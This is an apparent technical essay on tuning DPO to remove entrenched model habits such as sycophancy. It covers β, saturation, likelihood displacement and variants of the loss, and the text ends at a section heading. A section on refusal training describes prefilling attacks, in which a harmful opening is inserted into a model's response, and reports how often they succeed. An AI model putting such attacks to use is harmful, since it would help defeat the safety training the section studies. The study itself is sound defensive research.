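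The inner β remains, so pairs still saturate, but by the same algebra AdamW should offset some of that fading too. If every pair saturates at about the same rate, the gradients and AdamW's running estimate of their size shrink together, so the steps stay fairly large until ε or the learning rate schedule reduces them. AdamW does not offset the fading for a pair that saturates while others do not, because the others keep the running estimate large. A dataset aimed at a single habit may be closer to the first situation than general preference data is. Kruzhilov did not test this, and his sweep with SGD probably overstates how abruptly an AdamW run would stall on such data.

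### Which direction β works in

In the HelpSteer3 sweep, lowering β from 0.0025 to 0.0005 cut the KL per token from 1.00 to 0.04, although a lower β is usually understood to let the model move further from its reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the stronger claim that β sets the KL distance explicitly, because DPO steps towards the exact solution for that β. This describes the optimum, where the margin is the reward difference divided by β. A real run stops short of the optimum, by an amount that also depends on β.

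Published guides disagree on whether a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model or moves it further away. One Hugging Face page describes β both as the strength of the preference signal and as a parameter whose higher values mean less deviation from the reference model. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* also combines the two descriptions, saying that β "controls preference strength (higher = more conservative)". The AWS documentation says that β controls how strongly the model enforces the preference rankings, which most readers would take to mean that higher values enforce them more strongly. The tutorial *a smol course* explicitly says that lower values stay closer to the reference and higher ones align more strongly. An article in the newsletter cameronrwolfe made the same claim until a reader questioned it in the comments and received a reply conceding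 that a lower β allows more aggressive updates.

Both descriptions are partly right. A higher β produces larger updates at first under SGD, and the updates fade sooner. For values around 0.1 and an optimiser like AdamW, the safer rule is that a higher β changes the model less. A developer who raises β to remove a persistent behaviour will probably make training stall earlier.

### Loss curves at different values of β

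The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and one of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31, though the first model has moved twice as far. Comparing the losses of two runs with different values of β therefore does not show which run changed the behaviour more.

Kruzhilov found that two runs with nearly the same validation loss can move a model by very different amounts. He trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback at β = 0.01 and again at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. From the end of the first epoch the validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005, and after six epochs they were 0.521 and 0.522. The KL per token, however, was 0.81 in the first run and 0.28 in the second. On AlpacaEval 2 the first model had a length-corrected win rate of 48.6 per cent, while the second, which had moved less, had 62.4 per cent. A similar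 pair of runs on HelpSteer3 differed about tenfold in KL. The losses matched less closely on HH-RLHF, a noisier preference dataset, where those of a matched pair differed by up to 0.03.

For validation, Kruzhilov uses a score that avoids the problem, the average of −log σ(Δ − g) on held-out pairs. The score contains no β, and it is much closer to what matters for removal because Δ − g is the trained model's own log-odds in favour of the preferred response. In the HelpSteer3 sweep it fell only from 13.9 in the dead zone to 9.9 at the peak. A pair on which the preferred response leads contributes at most 0.69, so an average of 9.9 must come from pairs on which the rejected response is still well ahead. Some of those leads are surely due to length, as with the gaps on UltraFeedback, but the average margin at the peak was 152 nats, and even that was evidently not enough on many pairs.

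### The normalised loss

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and shifting it so that it starts at zero:

L_norm = (1/β) log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 ).

Dividing the loss by β changes the push to σ(−βΔ), which starts at one half for any β. The optimum stays the same because β is a positive constant. The stopping margin becomes (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), which has no dead zone or peak as β varies, so a lower β always takes the model further. Loss curves also become more informative, since two runs with the same βΔ but different margins now have different losses.

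Under SGD, dividing the DPO loss by β is the same as dividing the learning rate by β, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it gives better results. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates, he found no significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or on a test of instruction following. The benefit is easier tuning. The β inside the sigmoid is unchanged, and the loss still measures progress from the reference model, so the gradient weight still falls to 1 per cent of its starting value after 5.3/β nats of progress. If the reference gap is 14 nats and β is 1, the normalised loss stalls much as the original does.

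As β approaches zero, the normalised loss approaches −Δ/2, which is linear in Δ, so the updates never fade. At that point the reference model drops out of the gradient, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without limit. This method left Rafailov and colleagues' summariser repeating the word "when". Kruzhilov found training less stable at β = 0 than at any positive value he tried. Some fading is therefore useful, and the practical problem is delaying it until the preferred response has become more likely than the rejected one.

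### How much longer training helps

If a run ends with the unwanted response still ahead, an obvious remedy is to train for longer. A simplified calculation suggests when this will work. An SGD step with learning rate η changes the margin by about ηJ²βσ(−βΔ), where J is the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the model's weights, or how sensitive the margin is to small changes in them. Kruzhilov treats J as fixed, which is the fixed-Jacobian approximation. Writing K for ηJ² and t for the number of steps gives

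dΔ/dt = Kβσ(−βΔ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^(βΔ) and integrating from a margin of zero gives

Δ + (e^(βΔ) − 1)/β = Kβt.

Early in training the margin grows in proportion to t. Once the pair is saturated, the exponential term dwarfs the lone Δ, and dropping Δ leaves

Δ ≈ (1/β) log(1 + Kβ²t).

The margin now grows with the logarithm of the training time. Training ten times as long adds log(10)/β nats, or about 23 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.3 at β = 1. Training for three epochs, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, instead of one adds about 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.1 at β = 1. Raising the learning rate has the same effect as adding steps, since both change the margin only through the product Kt.

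A run that has reached 7 nats and needs 14 must, by the full equation, train for a total of about 2.6 times as long as it has so far at β = 0.1, and about 1,100 times as long at β = 1. Adding epochs is therefore a sensible remedy at β = 0.1 but impractical at β = 1.

By the same equation, training reaches a target margin Δ fastest when βΔ is exactly 2. The best β is therefore 2/Δ, which is 0.14 for a margin of 14 nats and 0.04 for one of 47. This helps explain the peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep, because a limited number of steps is enough to produce a peak, even without noise or tolerance. It also implies that the best β falls as training gets longer.

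This is a simplification, and Kruzhilov's measurements show how rough it is. He estimates J at about 250 at the start of the HelpSteer3 runs. With the learning rate schedule, that makes Kt about 57,000 over six epochs, and the equation then predicts a peak of 164 nats at β = 0.012. The measured peak was 152 nats at about β = 0.003, so the predicted height is close, perhaps by luck, but the predicted β is four times too high. Between β = 0.01 and 0.3, the predicted margins are two to four times the measured averages. J was not constant, rising to around 360 within the first epoch, and its logged value describes a whole batch, in which the gradients of different pairs partly cancel. The prediction is also for a training pair, while the measurements are on held-out pairs.

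There is less evidence on the logarithm itself. In the UltraFeedback run at β = 0.01, the validation loss fell by 0.028 between the first and third epochs and by only 0.005 over the next three. This slowdown is expected, but the learning rate was also decaying, which would slow any run. AdamW may soften the effect too, for the reason given above. A sweep over β and the number of epochs on implanted exploits, described later, tests this more directly.

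### Long responses saturate after tiny changes per token

The margin is a sum over tokens, so the same margin represents a smaller average change per token when the responses are longer. Suppose both responses in a pair are 500 tokens long and β is 0.1. The pair is then saturated at a margin of about 50 nats. If training spread that margin evenly over the 1,000 tokens, each token's log-probability would change by 0.05 nats, or about 5 per cent in probability. With β = 1, a change of half a per cent per token would saturate the pair.

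Changes this small may barely affect what the model does. If a flattering answer opens with "Yes", and the model gives that token a probability of 90 per cent, a drop of 0.05 nats brings it to 86 per cent. The same drop on every token of a 500-token answer makes that exact text 70 billion times less likely, but the model was never likely to produce it. Training may well concentrate the change on the tokens that distinguish the two responses, but the loss does not require this. A few dozen differences in formatting and phrasing could supply the whole margin while the model remains almost as likely to flatter. With one-word answers, the margin has to come from the answer itself.

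A common remedy is to divide each response's log-ratio by its length. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, does this because a summed margin partly reflects the two responses' difference in length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports that length normalisation gives shorter answers and more stable fine-tuning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the summed form is still more common in production, and normalising can hurt instruction following.

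*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models* says the summed form favours long responses, because the implicit reward tends to grow with length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says it can favour short ones, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. The second argument applies to raw log-probabilities, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability of the same response, so every response scores zero at the start of training, regardless of length.

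Dividing by length changes the scale of β. For two responses of L tokens each, applying β to per-token averages has the same effect as applying β/L to sums. *Limite 1B* uses a per-token β of 5, which is equivalent to a summed β of 0.01 on 500-token responses, at the bottom of the standard range of 0.01 to 0.2. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the coefficient by a reference length, taken from the training responses, so that the two forms agree on pairs of that length. A developer who switches on the length-normalised option in Hugging Face's trainer and leaves β at 0.1 is effectively using a summed β of 0.0002 on 500-token responses.

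*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added normalisation to a variant of DPO that weights some tokens more than others. Results on two chat benchmarks got significantly worse, even though the researchers raised β to 2.0 to compensate. They attribute this to the normalised loss optimising the average reward per token at the expense of the total.

When the aim is to remove a behaviour, normalising by length moves the problem from long answers to short ones. At a per-token β of 5, a pair of five-token answers is treated as if the summed β were 1, so the weight on its update falls to 1 per cent of its starting value once the margin reaches 5.3 nats. If the reference model favours the flattering answer by 14 nats, the updates will fade long before the honest answer becomes as likely. No single β, summed or per-token, suits a dataset that mixes one-line answers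 with long chains of reasoning.

### Losses with a target margin

In DPO, the updates from a preference pair shrink but never stop. Some variants instead set a target, and they differ in what they measure and in what happens once a pair reaches it.

| Loss | What training raises | When updates become small |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Δ, summed over tokens | Δ is several times 1/β |
| Per-token DPO | Increase over the reference in the preferred response's lead per token | The increase is several times 1/β |
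| IPO | Δ, summed over tokens | Δ is close to 1/(2β); beyond that, updates reverse |
| SimPO | The model's own lead per token | The lead is well above γ/β |
| ξ-DPO | The model's own lead per token, as a ratio between −1 and 1 | The ratio reaches ξ |

IPO's squared loss gives a push of 2(1/(2β) − Δ), which falls linearly to zero at the target. As Kruzhilov points out, the initial push is 1/β, so a lower β makes the updates larger, the reverse of DPO under SGD. Under the same fixed-Jacobian approximation, the time IPO takes to cover 90 per cent of the distance to its target doesn't depend on that distance, and there is no logarithmic slowdown. A developer who sets the target beyond the reference gap can therefore expect to reach it.

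SimPO drops the reference model. Its loss is −log σ(βm − γ), where m is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, and the constant γ sets the required lead. Because m depends only on the trained model, a pair always gets a strong push while the unwanted response is ahead per token. DPO's push can fade on such a pair because DPO measures progress against the reference. In SimPO, β still scales the push and determines how sharply it fades once m passes γ/β.

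Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, argue that SimPO's two settings, β and γ, are hard to tune because they interact. They describe β as a filter. When the preferred response leads by 0.5 nats per token, the pair still contributes to training at β = 5 but hardly at all at β = 10, while a higher β strengthens the push on pairs in the wrong order. They also varied γ while training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2 to 49.5 per cent on pairs whose responses were close together, but made almost no difference on pairs that were far apart, where the rate went from 31.5 to 30.2 per cent. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the data, but β also differed, at 2 for the close pairs and 10 for the distant ones. At γ = 6, the two runs therefore required leads of 3 nats and 0.6 nats per token, which could account for much of the contrast.

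Their own method, ξ-DPO, gets rid of both settings. Write a_w and a_l for the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss uses the ratio

m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|,

which always lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the preferred response is ahead. Multiplying both averages by β would change nothing, so β disappears. Training minimises the squared distance between m and a target ξ. A target of 0.35, one of the values they used, means that the rejected response must cost the model about twice as many nats per token as the preferred one. The push is strongest on the pairs furthest below the target. A function called LeakyReLU shrinks the updates almost to zero for pairs already past the target, so that training doesn't drag them back.

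The LeakyReLU made a large difference in runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ξ-DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 57.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with it and 21.7 per cent without it, which is below the 24.0 per cent of the model before preference training. Switching off all updates for pairs past the target gave 57.2 per cent, almost the same as the full method. IPO, which also pulls pairs back towards its target, scored 40.6 per cent in the same comparison, against 51.9 per cent for DPO, though the two losses differ in other ways.

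ξ-DPO had higher win rates than SimPO and DPO on general chat quality. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an older preference dataset, its win rate was 47.1 per cent, compared with 43.8 for SimPO and 40.2 for DPO. On Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 75.4 per cent for ξ-DPO, 72.4 for SimPO and 70.4 for DPO. These comparisons do not test whether the methods remove a specific habit.

The rule for choosing ξ would probably need to change for that purpose. Fan and colleagues compute m for every pair before training and set ξ at the 95th percentile if the two responses in a pair tend to be close in quality, or the 99.9th if they tend to be far apart. In ordinary preference data this gives a target well above zero, because the model already prefers the better response on many pairs. In a dataset built to remove an entrenched behaviour, the model may start out preferring the rejected response on nearly all of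 them. If it does so on more than 95 per cent, the 95th percentile is negative, and training would aim for a point where the model still prefers the unwanted response. A developer would then have to set a positive ξ by hand.

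## Where the probability goes when a response is pushed down

A developer who overcomes a large reference gap by lowering β or training for longer still has to check what the model does instead of the unwanted behaviour. The margin can grow while both responses in the pair become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The DPO loss does not specify which other responses gain the probability that the pair loses.

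Suppose that the model in the Concorde example can give only four responses. The table shows two invented outcomes of training.

| Response | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was Filton" (preferred) | 10% | 75% | 5% |
| "Yes, it was Weybridge" (rejected) | 30% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| "You're right, as usual" (not in the pair) | 50% | 13.5% | 90% |
| "I'm not sure" (not in the pair) | 10% | 10% | 4.9% |

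In both outcomes, the honest answer starts a third as likely as the rejected one and ends up 50 times as likely. The margin is therefore log 150, or 5.0 nats, in both, so the loss is the same. But the total rate of flattery falls from 80 to 15 per cent in outcome A and rises to 90 per cent in outcome B, where the honest answer loses half its probability.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

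### Gradient entanglement

Several groups had noticed by 2024 that DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an early explanation based on the average change in log-probability over responses drawn from the reference model. This average is minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. If the preferred responses are typical of the reference model, as they are after SFT on those same responses, they must on average become less likely. The argument doesn't apply when DPO is used to remove an entrenched behaviour, because the reference model rarely gives the preferred response.

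A more general explanation is that the model uses the same weights to compute the probabilities of both responses. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Every weight affects many logits, so an update meant to change the probability of one response also changes the probability of the other. If training on a single pair could adjust every logit independently, the preferred response would never lose probability.

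Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this interference does harm. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the log-probabilities by approximately

preferred: C ( ‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l )

rejected: C ( s_w·s_l − ‖s_l‖² ),

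where C is the learning rate multiplied by βσ(−βΔ). The inner product s_w·s_l measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and it appears in both lines, which is why the effect is called gradient entanglement. The preferred response gains and the rejected one loses only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths.

For example, let s_w have length 1, s_l length 2, and their inner product be 1.2. The log-probability of the preferred response changes by −0.2C and that of the rejected response by −2.8C. The margin grows by 2.6C, although the preferred response has become less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that the rejected response's gradient is often longer than the preferred one's, which explains why both responses usually become less likely.

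If the preferred response's gradient is much longer, the probabilities of both responses can rise. For removing a behaviour, this is arguably the worse failure, since the unwanted response becomes more likely while the loss improves. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues observed this too, when training on summaries of Reddit posts. They also showed, in simplified models, that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens, so it would be large for two sentences that differ only in "Filton" and "Weybridge".

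### The squeezing effect

With a softmax, a gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one option also raises the logit of every other option, in proportion to each one's current probability. The most likely of these therefore gains the most probability, and unlikely ones can lose probability even though their logits have risen. Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe this in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and call it the squeezing effect.

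The effect is strongest when the rejected option was already unlikely. If four options have probabilities of 79, 10, 10 and 1 per cent, pushing down the last with a step of size 1 reduces its probability to 0.2 per cent. The leading option rises to 89 per cent, and each of the middle two falls to 5.6 per cent. The rejected option loses less than 1 percentage point, while the middle two lose about 9 in total. If the same step pushes down the leading option instead, that option falls to 73 per cent and the middle two rise to nearly 13 per cent each.

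This is encouraging for the early stage of removing an entrenched behaviour, because the rejected response is then one of the model's most likely outputs, and pushing it down frees probability for others. The danger comes later, if training keeps pushing the response down once it is rare. The calculation also leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred response, which offsets the squeeze where the two responses share a context. After the responses diverge, no upward push offsets the downward push on each rejected token in that context. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than their simple case.

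Ren and Sutherland ran experiments on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of the two responses, of rephrased versions of each, and of unrelated sentences. All of these fell during DPO. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs, so the model was putting much more probability on its top token, whether or not that token was a good choice. They suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

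Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 nats and of rejected responses by 26.4, while the log-probability of the model's top choices rose by 5.9. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.6 nats, slightly more than that of the rejected responses DPO was trained to suppress.

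Squeezing also happens outside DPO. *SPS* (2026) derives it for whole sequences in reinforcement learning, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO. On-policy methods sample their bad examples from the current model, so they seldom push down a response that the model has already stopped giving, but DPO's rejected responses stay in the dataset however unlikely the model becomes to give them.

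### Displacement towards the opposite meaning

Razin and colleagues measured displacement by training models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses, which ruled out conflicting examples and long answers as causes. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went mostly to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

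The cause is how a model represents tokens. It holds a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. DPO moves the state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never". Both vectors point in a negative direction, and if "Never" points further that way, subtracting it from "No" gives a vector that points partly towards "Yes". For example, if the vectors are (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0.2) for "Yes", the difference between the first two is (0.5, 0.2). Moving the state along this difference changes the logit of "No" by −0.46 and that of "Never" by −0.75, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.54.

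For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), that compares the model's internal states across the two responses. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with low, middling and high scores. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. On low-scoring pairs they gained probability, so displacement is not inevitable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. This suggests that displacement depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, rather than on shared wording.

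The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took prompts asking for harmful help, sampled two answers to each from the model itself, and used DPO to favour refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of these prompts, so for over 70 per cent of them both answers were refusals, and training pushed down one refusal in favour of a similar one. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead.

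A dataset built to remove one behaviour should mostly avoid this problem, since only one response in each pair shows the behaviour. Razin and colleagues found that these mixed pairs tend to have lower scores than pairs of the same type. The risk returns if a developer ranks two bad answers by how bad they are, or keeps collecting pairs after the behaviour has become rare.

### Which model wrote the responses

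Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three effects: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. They derive the first two from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative with respect to it grows without limit (for β below 1), while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability shrinks to zero.

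This derivation overstates the imbalance. Changing a model's weights changes a response's probability in proportion to that probability, so a huge derivative with respect to a tiny probability need not mean a huge update. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two gradients always have the same magnitude, βσ(−βΔ), and shrink together. DPO's gradients are therefore balanced in the same sense as those for training a separate reward model, which Yan and colleagues show to be balanced and contrast with DPO's. Differences in the length and direction of the log-probabilities' gradients with respect to the model's weights explain the drop better.

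Their experiments used a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the unseen ones as training went on. The decline was mildest when the model was already likely to give both responses in a pair before training, as it is with on-policy data.

They then tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

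| Source of the training pairs | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both from the model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Preferred from elsewhere, rejected from the model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Preferred from the model, rejected from elsewhere | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both from elsewhere | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Using the model's own responses as both the preferred and rejected answers worked best at both model sizes. Using outside data for both hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. Developers who want to remove a behaviour often pair the model's own bad answer with a good one written by a person or another model, but that combination had almost no effect here. Tang and Khanna's sycophancy pairs avoid this problem because both responses come from the same model.

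### The disentanglement band

DPO gives its two pushes equal weight, but a loss need not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, write the update for any loss of this family as d_w s_w − d_l s_l, where d_w and d_l are the weights on raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one. Let r be the ratio d_w / d_l, and ρ the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is usually positive. To a first approximation, the preferred response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as

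ρ ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖ ≤ r ≤ ‖s_l‖ / ( ρ ‖s_w‖ ).

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. The probabilities of both responses fall when r is below the band and rise when r is above it. In DPO r is always 1, and the condition reduces to the one Yuan, Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. The band adds a way to choose r when equal weights fail.

In the example with gradients of length 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2, ρ is 0.6 and the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3, so DPO falls just below it. Chen and colleagues aim for the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, which is ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖, or 2 here. Their method, reward calibration, reaches it by multiplying d_w by √2 and dividing d_l by √2. The preferred response then gains 0.57C and the rejected one loses 1.13C. The margin therefore grows by 1.7C per step, compared with 2.6C under DPO, and this slower growth matters when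 the reference gap is large.

At the middle of the band, the update is proportional to the difference between the two gradients after both are scaled to the same length. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had already outlined a very similar remedy based on normalised gradients. Chen and colleagues extend the idea to many losses. They estimate gradient lengths from the model's last layer, which kept the extra training time on Mistral-7B to about 4 per cent.

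Their largest gain is hard to interpret. On Mistral-7B, reward calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. However, the uncalibrated model scored near chance on multiple-choice science questions (22.7 per cent) while solving school-level word problems about as well as any other model in the comparison. A quite different loss, DDRO, had exactly the same scores as DPO on three of the six tests. These results look more like a broken run or an evaluation fault than ordinary displacement. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the DPO run showed no such problems, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3, within the margin of error of the individual tests.

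The main limitation for removal is that the band concerns only the two responses in the pair. Both could move as intended while a third response, "You're right, as usual", gained more probability than either. Chen and colleagues did not measure any specific unwanted behaviour.

### Refusals under attack

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that when DPO trains a model to refuse harmful requests, the push towards the refusal saturates along with the push against the harmful answer. Their alternative, DOOR, separates the two goals. It uses SFT, at a weight that doesn't fade, to raise the probability of the refusal, and NPO to lower the probability of the harmful answer. It also trains the model to refuse after the first few words of a harmful answer, since attackers can insert those words at the start of the model's response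 (a prefilling attack).

| Method | Prefilling attacks that succeeded, Llama-3-8B | Same, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| DOOR with extra weight on key tokens | 3.4% | 0.5% |

DPO helped, but SFT on refusals left about a third as many successful attacks as DPO did on Llama and a sixth as many on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues examined token probabilities and found that DPO had made the harmful text unlikely, but that after a harmful opening the DPO model was also less likely than the original model to produce the refusal. This would be hard to spot in ordinary use, where the model never starts a harmful response.

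The comparison may understate how well DPO can do. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.5, at which updates nearly vanish once the margin reaches about 11 nats, and a lower value might have narrowed the gap. In one of the tests, which used attacks spread over several turns of conversation, DPO matched or beat the basic version of DOOR. For Gemma, 44.6 per cent of these attacks succeeded against the DPO version and 52.5 per cent against the DOOR version.

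### What harder and longer training costs

Zhao and colleagues trained for ten epochs and found that most of the protection came in the first. After that, DPO lost more general ability than the methods based on SFT. With DPO, Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ended at 47.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 before training and 51.3 after SFT. However, wrongful refusals of harmless requests tended to decline over time.

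*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had earlier reported the general pattern of over-optimisation, in which a model's quality declines as it keeps improving on its training objective. This occurred consistently with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and at several distances from the reference model.

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B for 200 steps at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, and probed logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. Each probe compares the log-probability per token of a right answer with that of a wrong one. In the main run on Mistral, the average logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and near those values the sign could change with the random seed. Qwen's scores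 changed smoothly with β. Llama's logic scores stayed negative and were lowest where the DPO margin was highest, with a correlation of −0.91. A developer who chose the Llama run with the highest margin would therefore have picked one of the worst at logic.

Pollanen also tested whether the order of training matters. Some copies of Mistral trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, while others first trained at 0.02 for 200 steps. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that the result depends on earlier settings as well as the final one, and concludes that training at a high β does lasting damage.

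The comparison behind that conclusion does not control for training length. The second group trained for twice as long, so the extra 200 steps could have caused the damage at any β. Pollanen also reads a higher β as stronger pressure, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section. The reported margins do rise with β, from 1.4 to 8.3, but common implementations multiply the margin by β before logging it. If Pollanen's did, the margins before scaling were about 2,800 nats at the lowest β and 83 at the highest. Each probe also has only two to four questions. The study is good evidence that margins can rise while abilities decline, but weak evidence about the effect of β.

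An informal exchange on an online forum in 2026 shows the same trade-off. A researcher tried to make Qwen3-30B talk like a pirate by running DPO with pirate speech as the preferred response and normal speech as the rejected one, but it didn't work. Training for longer and at a higher learning rate helped less than lowering β, which made the model speak like a pirate some of the time. However, the model also became worse at ordinary chat and mathematics, and sometimes wrote only endless brackets and asterisks. DPO caused a comparable collapse in reasoning models in trials described later.

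Both sets of examples came from a smaller Llama model, so the rejected responses may have been unlikely from the start, which is when squeezing is severe. A second participant added an instruction to play a fictional character, in both training and testing, and got a larger Qwen model to talk like a pirate on about 60 per cent of new prompts. The instruction presumably made pirate speech more likely to begin with, so a smaller margin was enough. These are two people's quick experiments, without published data, but they fit the mechanism.

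### What the usual remedies fix

The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, which gives the preferred response an upward push that doesn't fade. In the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, this prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusals further. The SFT term can also raise the probability of the rejected response. If β is 0.1 and the SFT term has a weight of 0.05, the preferred response initially gets twice the weight of the rejected one, which is ideal for the gradients in the running example. When the margin reaches 30 nats, the DPO part has faded and the ratio is about 12, far above the band, so the rejected response's probability starts to rise as well. Chen and colleagues saw both probabilities rise with contrastive preference optimisation, a loss that includes an SFT term (unrelated to the constrained method with the same initials).

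DPO-Positive, which researchers proposed in 2024, matches DPO while the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and adds a penalty when the response becomes less likely than that. This rules out outcome B in the opening example, but a similar outcome is still possible. If the honest answer stays at 10 per cent and the rejected one falls to 0.2 per cent, the margin is again 5 nats and the penalty is zero, yet "You're right, as usual" could have risen to 85 per cent. When the reference model has the unwanted behaviour, it gives the good answer a low probability, so that answer can stay unlikely without incurring a penalty. The researcher with the pirate data also tried DPO-Positive, and it helped less than lowering β.

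A retain set protects other abilities by adding ordinary prompts with good answers to the training data. It addresses the damage to chat and mathematics in the pirate experiment, but does not directly control which response replaces the rejected one on the target prompts. The protection is also incomplete. Zhao and colleagues gave their retain loss four times the weight of the safety loss, and Gemma still lost almost 6 points on HellaSwag under DPO.

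Other methods restrain the downward push. Ren and Sutherland first train the model with SFT on both responses, so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO begins. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the standard way 69 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 60 per cent of the time. Using this method to remove a behaviour would mean first training the model on that behaviour, which is probably unnecessary while the behaviour is still common. Mouiche and Bahi found that the method somewhat reduced the loss of probability for unrelated responses, but the log-probability of preferred responses still fell by 12.2 nats, no better than with plain DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to fast movement along the directions in which the loss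 curves most sharply, and reduces it with an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, pushes a rejected response down less once its tokens have become unlikely. In Pythia-410M, the log-probability of preferred responses rose by 1.2 to 1.3 nats instead of falling by 11.9, and that of unrelated responses fell by at most 3.9 instead of 27.6. However, the average margin was 8.5 to 8.9 nats, against 14.5 under DPO. Mouiche and Bahi argue that a smaller margin need not mean weaker learning, which is reasonable for general preference data. But if the reference model favours an unwanted response by 14 nats, a margin of 8.9 would leave that response about 160 times as likely as the preferred one.

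## Removing knowledge with preference losses

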